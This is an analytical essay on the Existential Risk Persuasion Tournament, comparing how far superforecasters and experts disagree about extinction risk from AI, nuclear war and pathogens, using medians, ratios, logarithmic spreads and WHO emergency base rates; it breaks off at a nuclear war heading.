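# Why forecasters disagree more about AI extinction risk than about pandemics and nuclear war

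## The forecasts to be explained and the people who made them

An existential risk is a risk of something that would kill everyone or nearly everyone, or otherwise end humanity's long-term prospects. Nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual candidates. People who study these risks often try to estimate their probability. No disaster on that scale has happened in recorded history, so they have to rely on their own judgement of the arguments. The largest tournament to collect such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how to make and test forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022.

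The XPT's 169 participants were either experts on the risks or "superforecasters", generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The two groups had four months to debate the question, with prizes for good arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts.

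This is odd because disagreement is itself evidence. If a careful person who has seen the same arguments gives a probability eight times yours, you both have some reason to think you missed something. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, the tournament's main report, call the failure to converge their most puzzling scientific question. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, that the two groups differed most on AI, in percentage points, and least on nuclear war. Stubbornness might explain why the groups didn't converge, but not why the gap was so much bigger for one risk than for another.

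### Who took part

There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with FRI. Hadshar and FRI's series page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverse these numbers. That can't be right, because Hadshar's own table has answers from 88 superforecasters on AI extinction, so there were more than 80.

The term "superforecaster" comes from a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, in which rival teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Each year it gave the title to the most accurate 2% of its thousands of volunteers, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The XPT's superforecasters had either earned the title in that period or done very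 well in later tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc. Their record comes mostly from short-term questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether their skill carries over to technical subjects or distant dates.

FRI found its experts by advertising and by writing to academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, so the group leans towards people who already took such risks seriously. Not all eighty were experts on AI, since Williams counts 14 specialists in biological risk among them. The 3% median for AI extinction comes from 29 answers.

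### How the argument ran

Clancy (2023) describes the tournament's four stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, a report that uses the XPT's biological forecasts to assess whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger.

Participants first submitted forecasts on their own. FRI then put them into online groups, with superforecasters and experts kept separate, where they discussed the questions and could submit again. In the third stage, it merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for more debate and another set of individual forecasts. In the last stage, the merged groups saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments, and everyone could change their forecasts once more. Because of this order, changes in the second stage can be attributed to discussion among participants of the same type, and changes in the third probably to discussion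 with the other type.

Each team also kept a wiki with the strongest case for its median forecast, the cases for higher and lower numbers that members found plausible, and the main points still in dispute. Williams warns that people contributed unevenly, so the wikis are not a full record of what everyone thought.

Clancy says that participants typically put in dozens of hours, but they had to divide that time among many questions. He counts 59. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* counts 172, presumably because many questions asked about several dates. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, complained afterwards that participants' efforts to persuade one another were spread over too many questions. According to his account, which the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, the organisers asked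 people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to work on more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes (questions whose answers would change a forecaster's estimate of the larger risk), such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability.

### What the money rewarded

At recruitment, FRI offered participants $2,000 to $10,000 each, depending on their engagement and accuracy. It could not wait to see whether their extinction forecasts were correct before paying them, because nobody would be alive to be paid if humanity went extinct, and few of the participants will be alive in 2100 if it survives. FRI therefore had to find something it could score sooner.

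For questions about 2024 and 2030, FRI promised prizes for accuracy, to be paid once the dates had passed. It also gave prizes for good written rationales. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster gave her own probability and separately predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would say. FRI rewarded the people whose predictions came closest to the actual answers. Skill at this is called intersubjective accuracy. The hope is that people who can predict what well-informed people will conclude are also good at forecasting the event. Hadshar cites some evidence that the two skills are correlated on short-range questions, but whether they are on long-range ones is unknown.

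Under these rules, a forecaster's own number for 2100 had almost no effect on their pay. An expert who believed 20%, and who correctly guessed that the superforecasters would say about 0.4%, lost no money by writing down 20%. The scheme paid people for understanding and persuading the other side, but not for changing their own forecasts. The lack of movement is therefore a bit less surprising than the phrase "paid to be accurate" would suggest.

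It is not clear that a better payment scheme was available. Astral Codex Ten points out that survival until 2100 would provide little evidence for choosing between a 3% forecast of extinction and a 0.4% one. The first implies a 97% chance of survival, and the second 99.6%.

### Extinction, catastrophe and how to measure a gap

In the XPT, *extinction* means that the world population falls below 5,000. A nuclear war that killed billions but left a few million people alive in the southern hemisphere would not count, and neither would a plague that missed one well-populated island.

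*Catastrophe* means the death, within a five-year period, of at least 10% of the people alive at its start, or 800 million people in a population of eight billion. It's unclear whether anything in recorded history qualifies. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

A *base rate* is how often an event of a given kind has happened in the past. When XPT teams considered the chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, they most often put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Extending an annual rate *p* over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 gives a probability of

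1 − (1 − *p*)^78,

which comes to between 21% and 24%, close to what several teams wrote down. Most forecasters then went lower, on the grounds that medicine has improved.

The *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the base rate, and forecasters often disagree about which cases to include. Williams describes forecasters who disagreed over whether to count only confirmed and successful uses of biological weapons or also attempts and suspected uses. Most counted only events that would have satisfied the question as written, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions. The rate was above zero for state attacks that kill at least a thousand people, because Japan used such weapons against China in the Second World War. There are no past cases of extinction by AI on any reading, so a forecaster who wants a reference class has to take one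 from other kinds of events.

The two median forecasts for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, are 2.6 percentage points apart and differ by a factor of about eight, just under one *order of magnitude* (a factor of ten). For small probabilities, the ratio is usually a better measure of disagreement than the gap in percentage points. For extinction by pathogens, natural and engineered together, Williams gives medians of 0.012% for superforecasters and 1.01% for biorisk experts, which are only one percentage point apart but differ by a factor of 84. The groups therefore disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but by these medians they disagreed more about pathogens in ratios. The 1.01% figure is less reliable because it is the median of only seven people. Medians also hide disagreement within each group, and individual AI estimates range over many orders of magnitude.

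### Agreement without convergence

*Agreement* means that estimates are close together at one moment, and *convergence* means that they have moved closer together over time. People often confuse the two, which weakens the argument because they have different causes. Two forecasters who extrapolate the same historical series will agree before they talk, so later debate cannot make them converge. Two others might start at 0.01% and 30%, talk for months and finish at 1% and 10%. They have converged a great deal but still disagree by a factor of ten.

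In their 2023 report on the XPT, Karger and colleagues describe minimal convergence over the course of the tournament, and they do not limit this finding to AI. The report therefore does not support the common summary that forecasters converged on pandemics and nuclear war but not on AI. Where the groups ended close together, they more likely started that way than converged.

FRI kept the questions on pathogen catastrophe and extinction out of the main tournament because of information hazards: participants might work out and write down ideas useful to someone planning an attack. (Hadshar attributes the worry to FRI's funders.) Participants instead answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament and gave no rationales, so their forecasts could not converge through debate. The main tournament did include 14 other biological questions, among them the one about pathogens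 killing 1% of humanity, and teams debated those in the usual way. Anyone comparing AI with pandemics therefore needs to specify which pandemic question they mean.

Participation also fell between the two surveys, from fourteen biorisk experts to seven. When half a group drops out, its median can shift even if nobody changes their mind. Williams checked for this, and the changes FRI highlights also hold among those who answered both surveys, but seven people is a small sample from which to infer a trend.

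One of the debated questions asked about declarations by the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty among nearly all states, the WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) when an extraordinary event threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. No minimum number of deaths is required. The WHO declared a PHEIC for COVID-19 in January 2020 and for mpox in July 2022, while the XPT was under way. Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so, that threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption, and that calls for a stronger international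 response. Before that date the WHO could use the word "pandemic", but it had no legal force.

The XPT included a question about WHO declarations of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) for outbreaks with at least 10,000 deaths. Astral Codex Ten calls this an easy question because a forecaster can count past declarations and extend the trend, and says that both groups mostly did so. They could therefore agree without persuading each other. Their agreement has little bearing on extinction, since a PHEIC could happen every other year for a century without bringing the world population anywhere near 5,000.

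### Three explanations, and what would count for each

Why, then, do the AI estimates lie so far apart?

Forecasters may disagree about AI extinction risk because nobody knows how capable AI systems will become, how soon, or what they will do, and reasonable people make different guesses. If this explanation is right, forecasters should also disagree about intermediate questions, such as when AI will match human workers or whether its developers will keep control of it, and their extinction estimates should converge when they are asked to assume the same answers to those questions.

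Perhaps forecasters disagree because the risk is hard to quantify. A forecaster can have a settled view that AI extinction is possible but very unlikely and still have no good way to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. If so, the same person's answer should change a lot when the wording changes, for instance from percentages to odds. Estimates should also vary about as widely for other unprecedented disasters, including ones whose mechanism everybody understands.

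Or perhaps the forecasters disagree because they know different things and hold different general views about how fragile the world is. If so, one should be able to guess a person's AI estimate from their background and their estimates of unrelated risks. Sharing the missing facts should close only the part of the gap that comes from differences in knowledge.

These explanations can all be true at once. The best-known finding from the XPT, that participants did not change their minds, does not distinguish between them very well, because people might keep their forecasts either because they have different outlooks or because no available argument could resolve their uncertainty.

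Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, groups the explanations differently in Luisa Rodriguez's interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He lists four hypotheses about AI in particular: participants did not engage properly with one another, they expect different things in the short run, they expect different things in the long run, and they have different worldviews. The two about expectations fall under uncertainty about the technology, and the other two under knowledge and outlook. Karger discusses the difficulty of choosing a number separately, as a caveat on all the XPT's results. He thinks nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that both groups' estimates could be too high or too low.

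## Measuring how far the estimates disagree

Whether forecasters disagree more about AI than about nuclear war or pandemics depends on how you measure disagreement. You can subtract one estimate from another or divide one by the other, and you can compare the medians of groups or the answers of individuals. On most of these measures AI is the most disputed risk, but on one it ties with nuclear war, and on a few it comes second.

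### The gaps between superforecasters and experts

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, as they stood at the end of the tournament. The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* "Experts" means specialists in the risk in question, and the number who answered is in brackets. The last column is the higher median divided by the lower.

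| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% (30) | 9.87 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% (13) | 4 | 2 |
| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% (7) | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Natural-pathogen catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% (7) | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% (29) | 2.62 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% (13) | 0.476 | 7.4 |
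| Engineered-pathogen extinction | 0.01% | 1% (7) | 0.99 | 100 |
| Natural-pathogen extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% (7) | 0.0082 | 5.6 |

In percentage points, AI has the widest gap for both catastrophe and extinction. In ratios, AI has the widest gap for catastrophe, but engineered pathogens (for which there were seven experts) have a much wider gap for extinction.

The nuclear extinction row gives the least support to the usual claim that forecasters disagree more about AI. The gap in percentage points is less than a fifth of the gap for AI, but the ratio between the two groups' estimates is 7.4 for nuclear extinction and 7.9 for AI extinction, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few forecasters. The groups agree better about nuclear *catastrophe*, where they differ by a factor of two. They agree better still about whether a nuclear weapon will kill more than 1,000 people in a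 single event by 2030, which superforecasters put at 4% and nuclear experts at 4.5%, though only four of the experts answered.

If you are deciding how much to spend on reducing a risk, the relevant measure is the difference in percentage points. Estimates of 0.01% and 0.0001% are two orders of magnitude apart, but in a population of eight billion their expected death tolls differ by about 800,000. Estimates of 10% and 3% are only half an order of magnitude apart, but their expected death tolls differ by 560 million. If you want to know whether two people think about a risk in a similar way, the ratio is usually more informative, because someone who says 0.0001% probably has a very different picture of the world from someone who says 0.01%.

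Dividing a group's median extinction estimate by its median catastrophe estimate for the same risk gives a rough idea of how likely the group thinks a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everybody. It is rough because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. For AI, the result is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, which is quite close. For nuclear war, it is about 2% and 7%; for engineered pathogens, about 1% and 33%; and for natural pathogens, about 0.2% and 1.2%.

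The groups disagree mostly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen, but for nuclear war and pathogens they disagree more about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute interprets the nuclear figures similarly, suggesting that the groups may differ more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of a war.

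The comparison between AI and nuclear war also depends on the date. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median is 0.02% and the superforecasters' is 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. The corresponding nuclear medians are 0.02% and 0.001%, a ratio of 20. The ratios fall to 37 for AI and 12 for nuclear war by 2050, and they are almost equal by 2100. The gaps in percentage points follow the opposite pattern. Both are about 0.02 points for 2030, but by 2100 the AI gap is more than five times the nuclear one. Someone using ratios would therefore conclude that forecasters disagree much more about AI than about nuclear war for 2030 but not for 2100, and someone using percentage points would conclude the reverse.

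### Who counts as an expert

The ratios also depend on who is included in each group. The superforecasters put nuclear extinction at 0.074%. The nuclear specialists' figure is 7.4 times that, the general existential-risk experts' median of 0.7% is 9.5 times, and the 0.19% median of experts in other fields is only 2.6 times. The public survey that FRI ran alongside the tournament had a median of 2%, which is 27 times the superforecasters' figure.

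The median tournament forecasts for AI also change when the sample is limited to people who answered FRI's survey after the tournament. Of the 29 AI experts who forecast the risk of extinction from AI, 21 answered the survey. Their median forecast was 2%, compared with 3% for all 29. The median for the 78 superforecasters who answered was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all the superforecasters who forecast this risk.

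Selecting participants more deliberately shrinks the gap a lot. Hadshar separates out the fifth of each group who were best at predicting what other participants would say. Among them, the median estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 is 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, a ratio of 2.7. This ratio is weak evidence because that top fifth includes only five experts. The superforecasters' advantage in this scoring also came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have talked to one another a lot. Experts who predicted superforecasters well may have done so because they already thought like them.

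Some incorrect medians are also in circulation. The nuclear experts' median forecasts for extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 sometimes appear as 0.075%, 1.2% and 3%, but FRI's own table gives 0.02%, 0.12% and 0.55%. The higher figures are probably slips. If 3% were correct, the nuclear experts' median for 2100 would be 40 times the superforecasters', and nuclear war would look much more disputed than AI. The superforecasters' median for nuclear catastrophe by 2050 is 1.83%, but it sometimes appears as 0.01%, which is their median for extinction.

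Before and after the tournament, FRI also asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, assign 100 new researchers, and spend $50 billion in a world that currently spent nothing on prevention. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first for the $50 billion in the second survey. The groups therefore mostly agreed on which risk should come first for extra money, even though their estimates of the probability of AI extinction differed by a factor of eight. Hadshar guesses that superforecasters thought AI safety was short of funds, although they considered the risk fairly low.

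### Individual answers

FRI published the individual forecasts, so readers can compare forecasters as well as medians. The comparison needs a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the probability by ten. Half of the superforecasters' answers on AI extinction by 2100 are between 0 and 0.38%, and on an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%, one in a million and one in 300 look the same.

Ordinary statistics have the same problem. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters had a median of 0.0001% and a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, 26,000 times as large. One superforecaster answered 21.9% in the first stage. A single answer like that would give a standard deviation of 2.3 points even if the other 87 people all said zero, so a standard deviation this large may reflect only one person's answer. On a logarithmic scale, that answer is about five orders of magnitude above the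 median, which is extreme but does not outweigh all the others.

The next table covers extinction by 2100 and includes every participant who gave an answer above zero. The third column covers natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, but not pathogens. Of these participants, 5% gave estimates below the *5th percentile* and 5% gave estimates above the *95th percentile*.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Natural hazards |
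|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.00009% | 0.0007% | 0.00002% |
| Median | 1% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 95th percentile | 37% | 4% | 1% |
| 95th divided by 5th, as annual risk | 489,000 | 5,760 | 66,500 |

The bottom row uses annual risk. A total probability *P* over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 corresponds to a constant annual risk of

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/78).

A 37% chance by 2100, for example, works out at 0.593% a year. The conversion changes the result slightly. Dividing the total probabilities directly gives a lower ratio for AI, about 390,000, because total probabilities bunch up as they approach 100%. The ratio for nuclear war hardly changes.

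The middle 90% of answers span 5.7 orders of magnitude for AI, 4.8 for natural hazards and 3.8 for nuclear war. People disagreed most about AI, but they also disagreed more about asteroids and volcanoes than about nuclear war, so part of the explanation must cover why nuclear estimates are unusually close together. Even so, the middle 90% of nuclear estimates run from about 1 in 140,000 to 1 in 25. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) likewise found "profound disagreements" about how a nuclear crisis would escalate, including over the most likely pathways and how far the nature of the first crisis would shape what followed.

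On a logarithmic scale, practically all of the extra disagreement about AI, compared with nuclear war, comes from people who think AI extinction is extraordinarily unlikely. The 95th percentile is about as far above the median for AI (37 times higher) as for nuclear war (40 times higher). But the 5th percentile is roughly 11,000 times lower than the median for AI and only 140 times lower for nuclear war.

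Measured in percentage points, the disagreement comes from the high estimates. The 95th percentile is 37% for AI and 4% for nuclear war, while the differences among the low estimates are negligible. Both measures show more disagreement about AI than about nuclear war, but the ratio of 489,000 reflects how low the lowest AI estimates are rather than how many forecasters are very worried about AI.

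### What to do with zeros

Seven of the 163 participants who answered for AI and 10 of the 161 who answered for nuclear war gave a probability of exactly zero. Most were superforecasters (6 and 8, respectively). Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind. Some may have meant this, and others may have rounded down a very small number.

Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst has to drop or adjust these answers, and the ratios above drop them. Zeros make up 4.3% of the AI answers and 6.2% of the nuclear ones. If they are included, the 5th percentile for nuclear war becomes zero, and the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th becomes infinite. The 5th percentile for AI stays just above zero, so its ratio stays finite. The ranking reverses because the share of zeros is above 5% for nuclear war and below 5% for AI, a difference of only a handful of people.

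Another option is to replace each zero with a tiny number, such as one in a quadrillion, but the result depends on the number you choose. Suppose the other 151 people who answered the nuclear question had all said 0.1%. Replacing the ten zeros with one in a quadrillion would still produce a standard deviation of 2.9 orders of magnitude, while replacing them with one in a billion would produce half that.

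The full range from lowest to highest is even less reliable. For AI, leaving out zeros, the answers run from 1 in 100 billion to about 92%, a factor of around 90 billion. For nuclear war, they run from 1 in a trillion to 50%, a factor of 500 billion. By this measure, forecasters disagree more about nuclear war than about AI, because a single forecaster answered 1 in a trillion.

A better choice is the *interquartile range* of the base-10 logarithms. With the answers ranked from lowest to highest, this is the difference between the logarithms of the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the list. A value of 2 means that the higher answer is a hundred times the lower. If fewer than a quarter of the answers are zero, they can be ranked lowest without choosing a small positive number to replace them.

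### Differences within groups

Calculating the interquartile range separately for each group is also useful. The percentiles for all participants combine groups with very different medians, so some of the spread comes from the gap between superforecasters and experts.

Within groups, AI estimates are still somewhat more scattered overall. Superforecasters disagree among themselves more about AI than about nuclear war or natural hazards. AI experts disagree among themselves about AI roughly as much as superforecasters do, but their median estimate is higher. Two of the 29 AI experts gave answers far below the rest, and the other answers are spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. AI experts' estimates for nuclear war are more scattered than superforecasters' estimates.

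Nuclear experts are an exception, because their answers on nuclear war are slightly more scattered than their answers on AI. There are so few of them that this could easily be noise, but it is some evidence against the idea that people who know a subject well will agree about its risks. The general existential-risk experts, about fifteen people, agree with each other the most. Their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 mostly fall within one or two orders of magnitude, perhaps because many of them had read the same arguments before taking part.

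Forecasts for 2030 are generally more scattered than forecasts for 2100, especially on AI. The AI experts' answers for 2030 span about ten orders of magnitude. One likely reason is that probabilities cannot go above 100%. A worried forecaster's 50% for 2100 could at most double, while a sceptic's probability can keep shrinking toward zero as the deadline gets closer. Another is that a forecast for 2030 depends heavily on whether very powerful AI could exist by then, and someone who is sure it couldn't will give a probability close to zero.

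### Choosing an average

Anyone who wants one number for the whole tournament has to choose an average. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, so a few high estimates can dominate it. The geometric mean averages the logarithms instead, so very low estimates pull it down. The median is the middle estimate, and how extreme the others are doesn't affect it. If three forecasters say 0.001%, 1% and 30%, the arithmetic mean is 10.3%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean is 0.31%.

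Here are the three averages for the XPT, again as annual risk and leaving out zeros:

| | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% |
| Geometric mean | 0.00548% | 0.00094% |
| Highest divided by lowest | 21.8 | 22.2 |

Over the 78 years, the AI figures amount to about 9%, 1% and 0.4%. A headline could truthfully report any of the three as the same people's average forecast. The choice of average also changes the comparison between risks. AI extinction is ten times as likely as nuclear extinction by the median, but only about six times as likely by either mean.

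The ratio of the mean to the geometric mean, in the bottom row, is about 22 for both AI and nuclear war, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that people disagree equally about the two risks. It is the product of two ratios that differ between the risks. The mean is 9 times the median for AI and 16 times the median for nuclear war, because the highest AI answers are already near the ceiling of 100% and can't raise the mean much further. The median is 2.4 times the geometric mean for AI and 1.4 times for nuclear war, because AI has the longer tail of very low answers. These figures exclude answers of zero, which would make the geometric mean zero and the ratio infinite for both risks.

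FRI reports medians, which seems sensible given the problems that extreme estimates cause. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on questions that have since been settled, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. This is a good reason to prefer the median to any one person's estimate. It does not show whether the median is more accurate than other averages when the probabilities are tiny, and the median does not measure how far apart forecasters are.

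### Movement during the tournament

All of these figures describe the end of the tournament. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, so most of the agreement on nuclear catastrophe was probably there from the first forecasts. Forecasts on that question may still have converged slightly.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with AI alone in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. A group of people concerned about AI and a group of sceptics were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and again neither group moved much towards the other.

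For pathogens, the two surveys allow a direct comparison. Williams reports the changes in orders of magnitude, so the starting medians below are approximate.

| Extinction by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | about 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens, biorisk experts | slightly under 1% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | about 0.02% | 0.0018% |
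| Natural pathogens, biorisk experts | about 0.1% | 0.01% |

The medians for catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude in both groups.

On engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median fell about tenfold over four months, while the experts' rose a little. The ratio between them grew from roughly 10 to roughly 100, the widest in the first table. The experts' small rise means little because so few of them answered, but the superforecasters' drop is based on answers from 73 people.

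The superforecasters' fall from 0.1% to 0.01% is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it would be easy to miss if measured in points. Both groups lowered their estimates for natural pathogens about tenfold. The gap between them shrank from around 0.08 percentage points to 0.008, but the experts' median remained between five and six times the superforecasters'.

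## Comparing questions of the same kind: pandemics and nuclear war

Forecasters can agree on a probability without agreeing about causes if they all start from the same list of past events. This happens with outbreaks that the WHO declares emergencies. It happens less with plagues that kill one person in a hundred, and hardly at all with engineered pathogens or nuclear war, where forecasters have to choose which events to list.

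### Forecasting a WHO declaration

The WHO has declared nine public health emergencies of international concern since the current rules took effect in June 2007. The first eight were for swine flu in April 2009, polio in May 2014, Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, Zika in February 2016, Ebola in eastern Congo in July 2019, COVID-19 in January 2020, and mpox in July 2022 and again in August 2024. The ninth came on 17 May 2026, for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda (Emirati news agency WAM, *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency*, 2026).

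Nine declarations in the 19.4 years to November 2026 make a rate of 0.46 a year. If declarations come independently of one another and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one in a given period is

1 − e^(−rate × years).

Over five years, the rate times the number of years is 2.3, and e^(−2.3) is 0.10, so the chance is 90%. Starting the count at the first declaration, in April 2009, gives a rate of 0.51 a year and a chance of 92%. This slightly overstates the rate, because the period is chosen to begin with a declaration, but the chance barely changes.

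The assumptions behind the formula are only roughly true. The polio and West African Ebola declarations came three months apart, and before them the WHO went five years without declaring anything. A gap that long isn't very surprising, since the formula gives any particular five-year period a 10% chance of having no declarations. The WHO also has some discretion, so a forecaster is partly predicting how officials will behave. Its emergency committee advised against a declaration for the eastern Congo outbreak three times before July 2019. One of those times, it reasoned that a declaration would bring no added benefit, which is not among the legal criteria.

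An actual forecast came very close to this arithmetic. In February 2024, 25 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined forecast of 47.7% for a new PHEIC by 31 August 2025, with a band from 44% to 54% (Metaculus, *Will the WHO declare a new so-called Public health emergency*, 2024). At that time there had been seven declarations in 16.6 years, or 0.42 a year, and the question covered 19 months. The formula gives 49%, or 53% if the count starts in April 2009, and both are inside the band.

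The question resolved yes on 14 August 2024, when the WHO declared the second mpox emergency. That result slightly favors a forecast of 70% over one of 48%, but a single result can't show which forecast was right.

The XPT's question about PHEICs with at least 10,000 deaths has fewer past events to count. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts both expected about two by 2030, and Williams notes that the experts' number was slightly lower. Three emergencies had passed that threshold when the tournament began: COVID-19, swine flu (about 18,000 laboratory-confirmed deaths) and West African Ebola, which killed over 11,000 people according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*. Three in 15 years is 0.2 a year, which would mean 1.7 more by the end of 2030. Counting one event fewer would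 give 1.1, and counting one more would give 2.3, so a forecaster who relies on this count would probably say one or two.

No emergency declared since the tournament began has reached 10,000 deaths, but the current Ebola outbreak might. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 5,678 deaths among confirmed cases by 17 November 2026, 720 of them in the previous three weeks. At that pace, the total would pass 10,000 in late March 2027.

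### Natural pandemics that kill one person in a hundred

One percent of humanity is about 80 million people today. COVID-19 killed far fewer, and the last natural pandemic that probably killed 1% of the world's population was the influenza of 1918. Any earlier cases date from centuries when nobody kept reliable counts of deaths or population.

XPT teams disagreed about how far back in history to look and which records of old epidemics to trust. Williams reports that the teams' base rates for a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within five years mostly lay between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, equivalent to between one and five such plagues in a thousand years. Those rates imply a 7.5% to 32% chance of such a pandemic by 2100. The most common choice, 0.3% to 0.35% a year, implies a 20% to 24% chance.

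The final medians were much lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biorisk experts. These are equivalent to annual rates of about 0.047% and 0.11%, or one such pandemic every 2,100 and 920 years, respectively. The superforecasters therefore cut the most common base rate by a factor of about seven, and the experts by a factor of about three.

Teams that cut it usually cited antibiotics, faster vaccine development, disease surveillance, better hygiene and a healthier population. One team instead questioned the reference class. Many of the worst epidemics on record happened when a disease reached people who had never been exposed to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. Most human diseases have now spread nearly everywhere, so a disaster of that kind would need a new pathogen, and the old cases should perhaps count for less.

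Forecasters also had reasons to go higher. Denser settlement, changes in land use and a warming climate may bring people into contact with new pathogens more often, air travel spreads them faster, and older populations are more vulnerable. The size of the cut was mostly a matter of judgement. Williams found that teams listed considerations on both sides, often without saying how much weight each deserved.

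Even so, the two medians differ only by a factor of 2.2. I think the base rate mattered here mainly as a starting point. A forecaster who started at 22% and thought modern medicine had lowered the risk had to decide by how much. To get to 0.01%, they would have had to claim that medicine had removed more than 99.9% of the risk. A forecaster with no starting point could give the same estimate without making that claim.

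### Engineered pathogens

There are almost no past cases from which to estimate the risk from engineered pathogens, and one disputed event can change the estimate. Mongol forces besieging the Crimean port of Caffa in 1346 are said to have used plague-ridden corpses as weapons. If that is how the Black Death reached Europe, a biological attack has already killed many millions of people. Williams notes that several historians think it more likely that the plague arrived another way, in which case no known biological attack has killed close to that many.

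Forecasters who agreed that the past was no guide still disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus that is both deadly and contagious enough, and about whether anyone who had one would use it. Many thought that states and terrorists would prefer weapons they could aim. Others replied that an indiscriminate weapon might appeal to a state without nuclear weapons or to a group that wanted to kill everyone, and that technology might make such weapons cheaper or more selective.

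Superforecasters and biorisk experts disagree relatively little about whether an engineered pathogen will kill over 1% of humanity. Their median forecasts were 4% and 10.25%, a ratio of 2.6, which is hardly more than for natural pathogens. They also roughly agree about how often such an event would go on to kill 10% of humanity. The superforecasters' figures imply about one in five, and the experts' figures imply about three in ten. The hundredfold gap on extinction comes mostly from how likely they think a catastrophe of that size is to end in extinction.

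The experts were far more worried about extinction than the superforecasters were, but they expected fewer of the large biological attacks that might lead to it, which makes their position harder to understand. They expected 3.4 biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, against the superforecasters' 2. For attacks with at least 100,000 deaths, however, the experts' median was zero, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 by states and 0.038 by others. The experts also expected slightly fewer laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people, at 0.5 against 0.68.

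Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The dates may also matter, because the attack questions stop at 2050 and the extinction question runs to 2100. Debate about the routes would not have settled the larger disagreement, because the groups' estimates for them were already fairly close.

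Clancy's study of the returns to science shows that the disagreement has practical consequences. He finds strongly positive returns if he leaves out the possibility that an engineered pandemic ends advanced civilisation. Once he includes it, the answer depends on how much one values the distant future and on whose forecasts one uses. If the risk is a hundred times higher, a much smaller concern for future generations is enough to make faster science look not worth the risk.

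### Nuclear war

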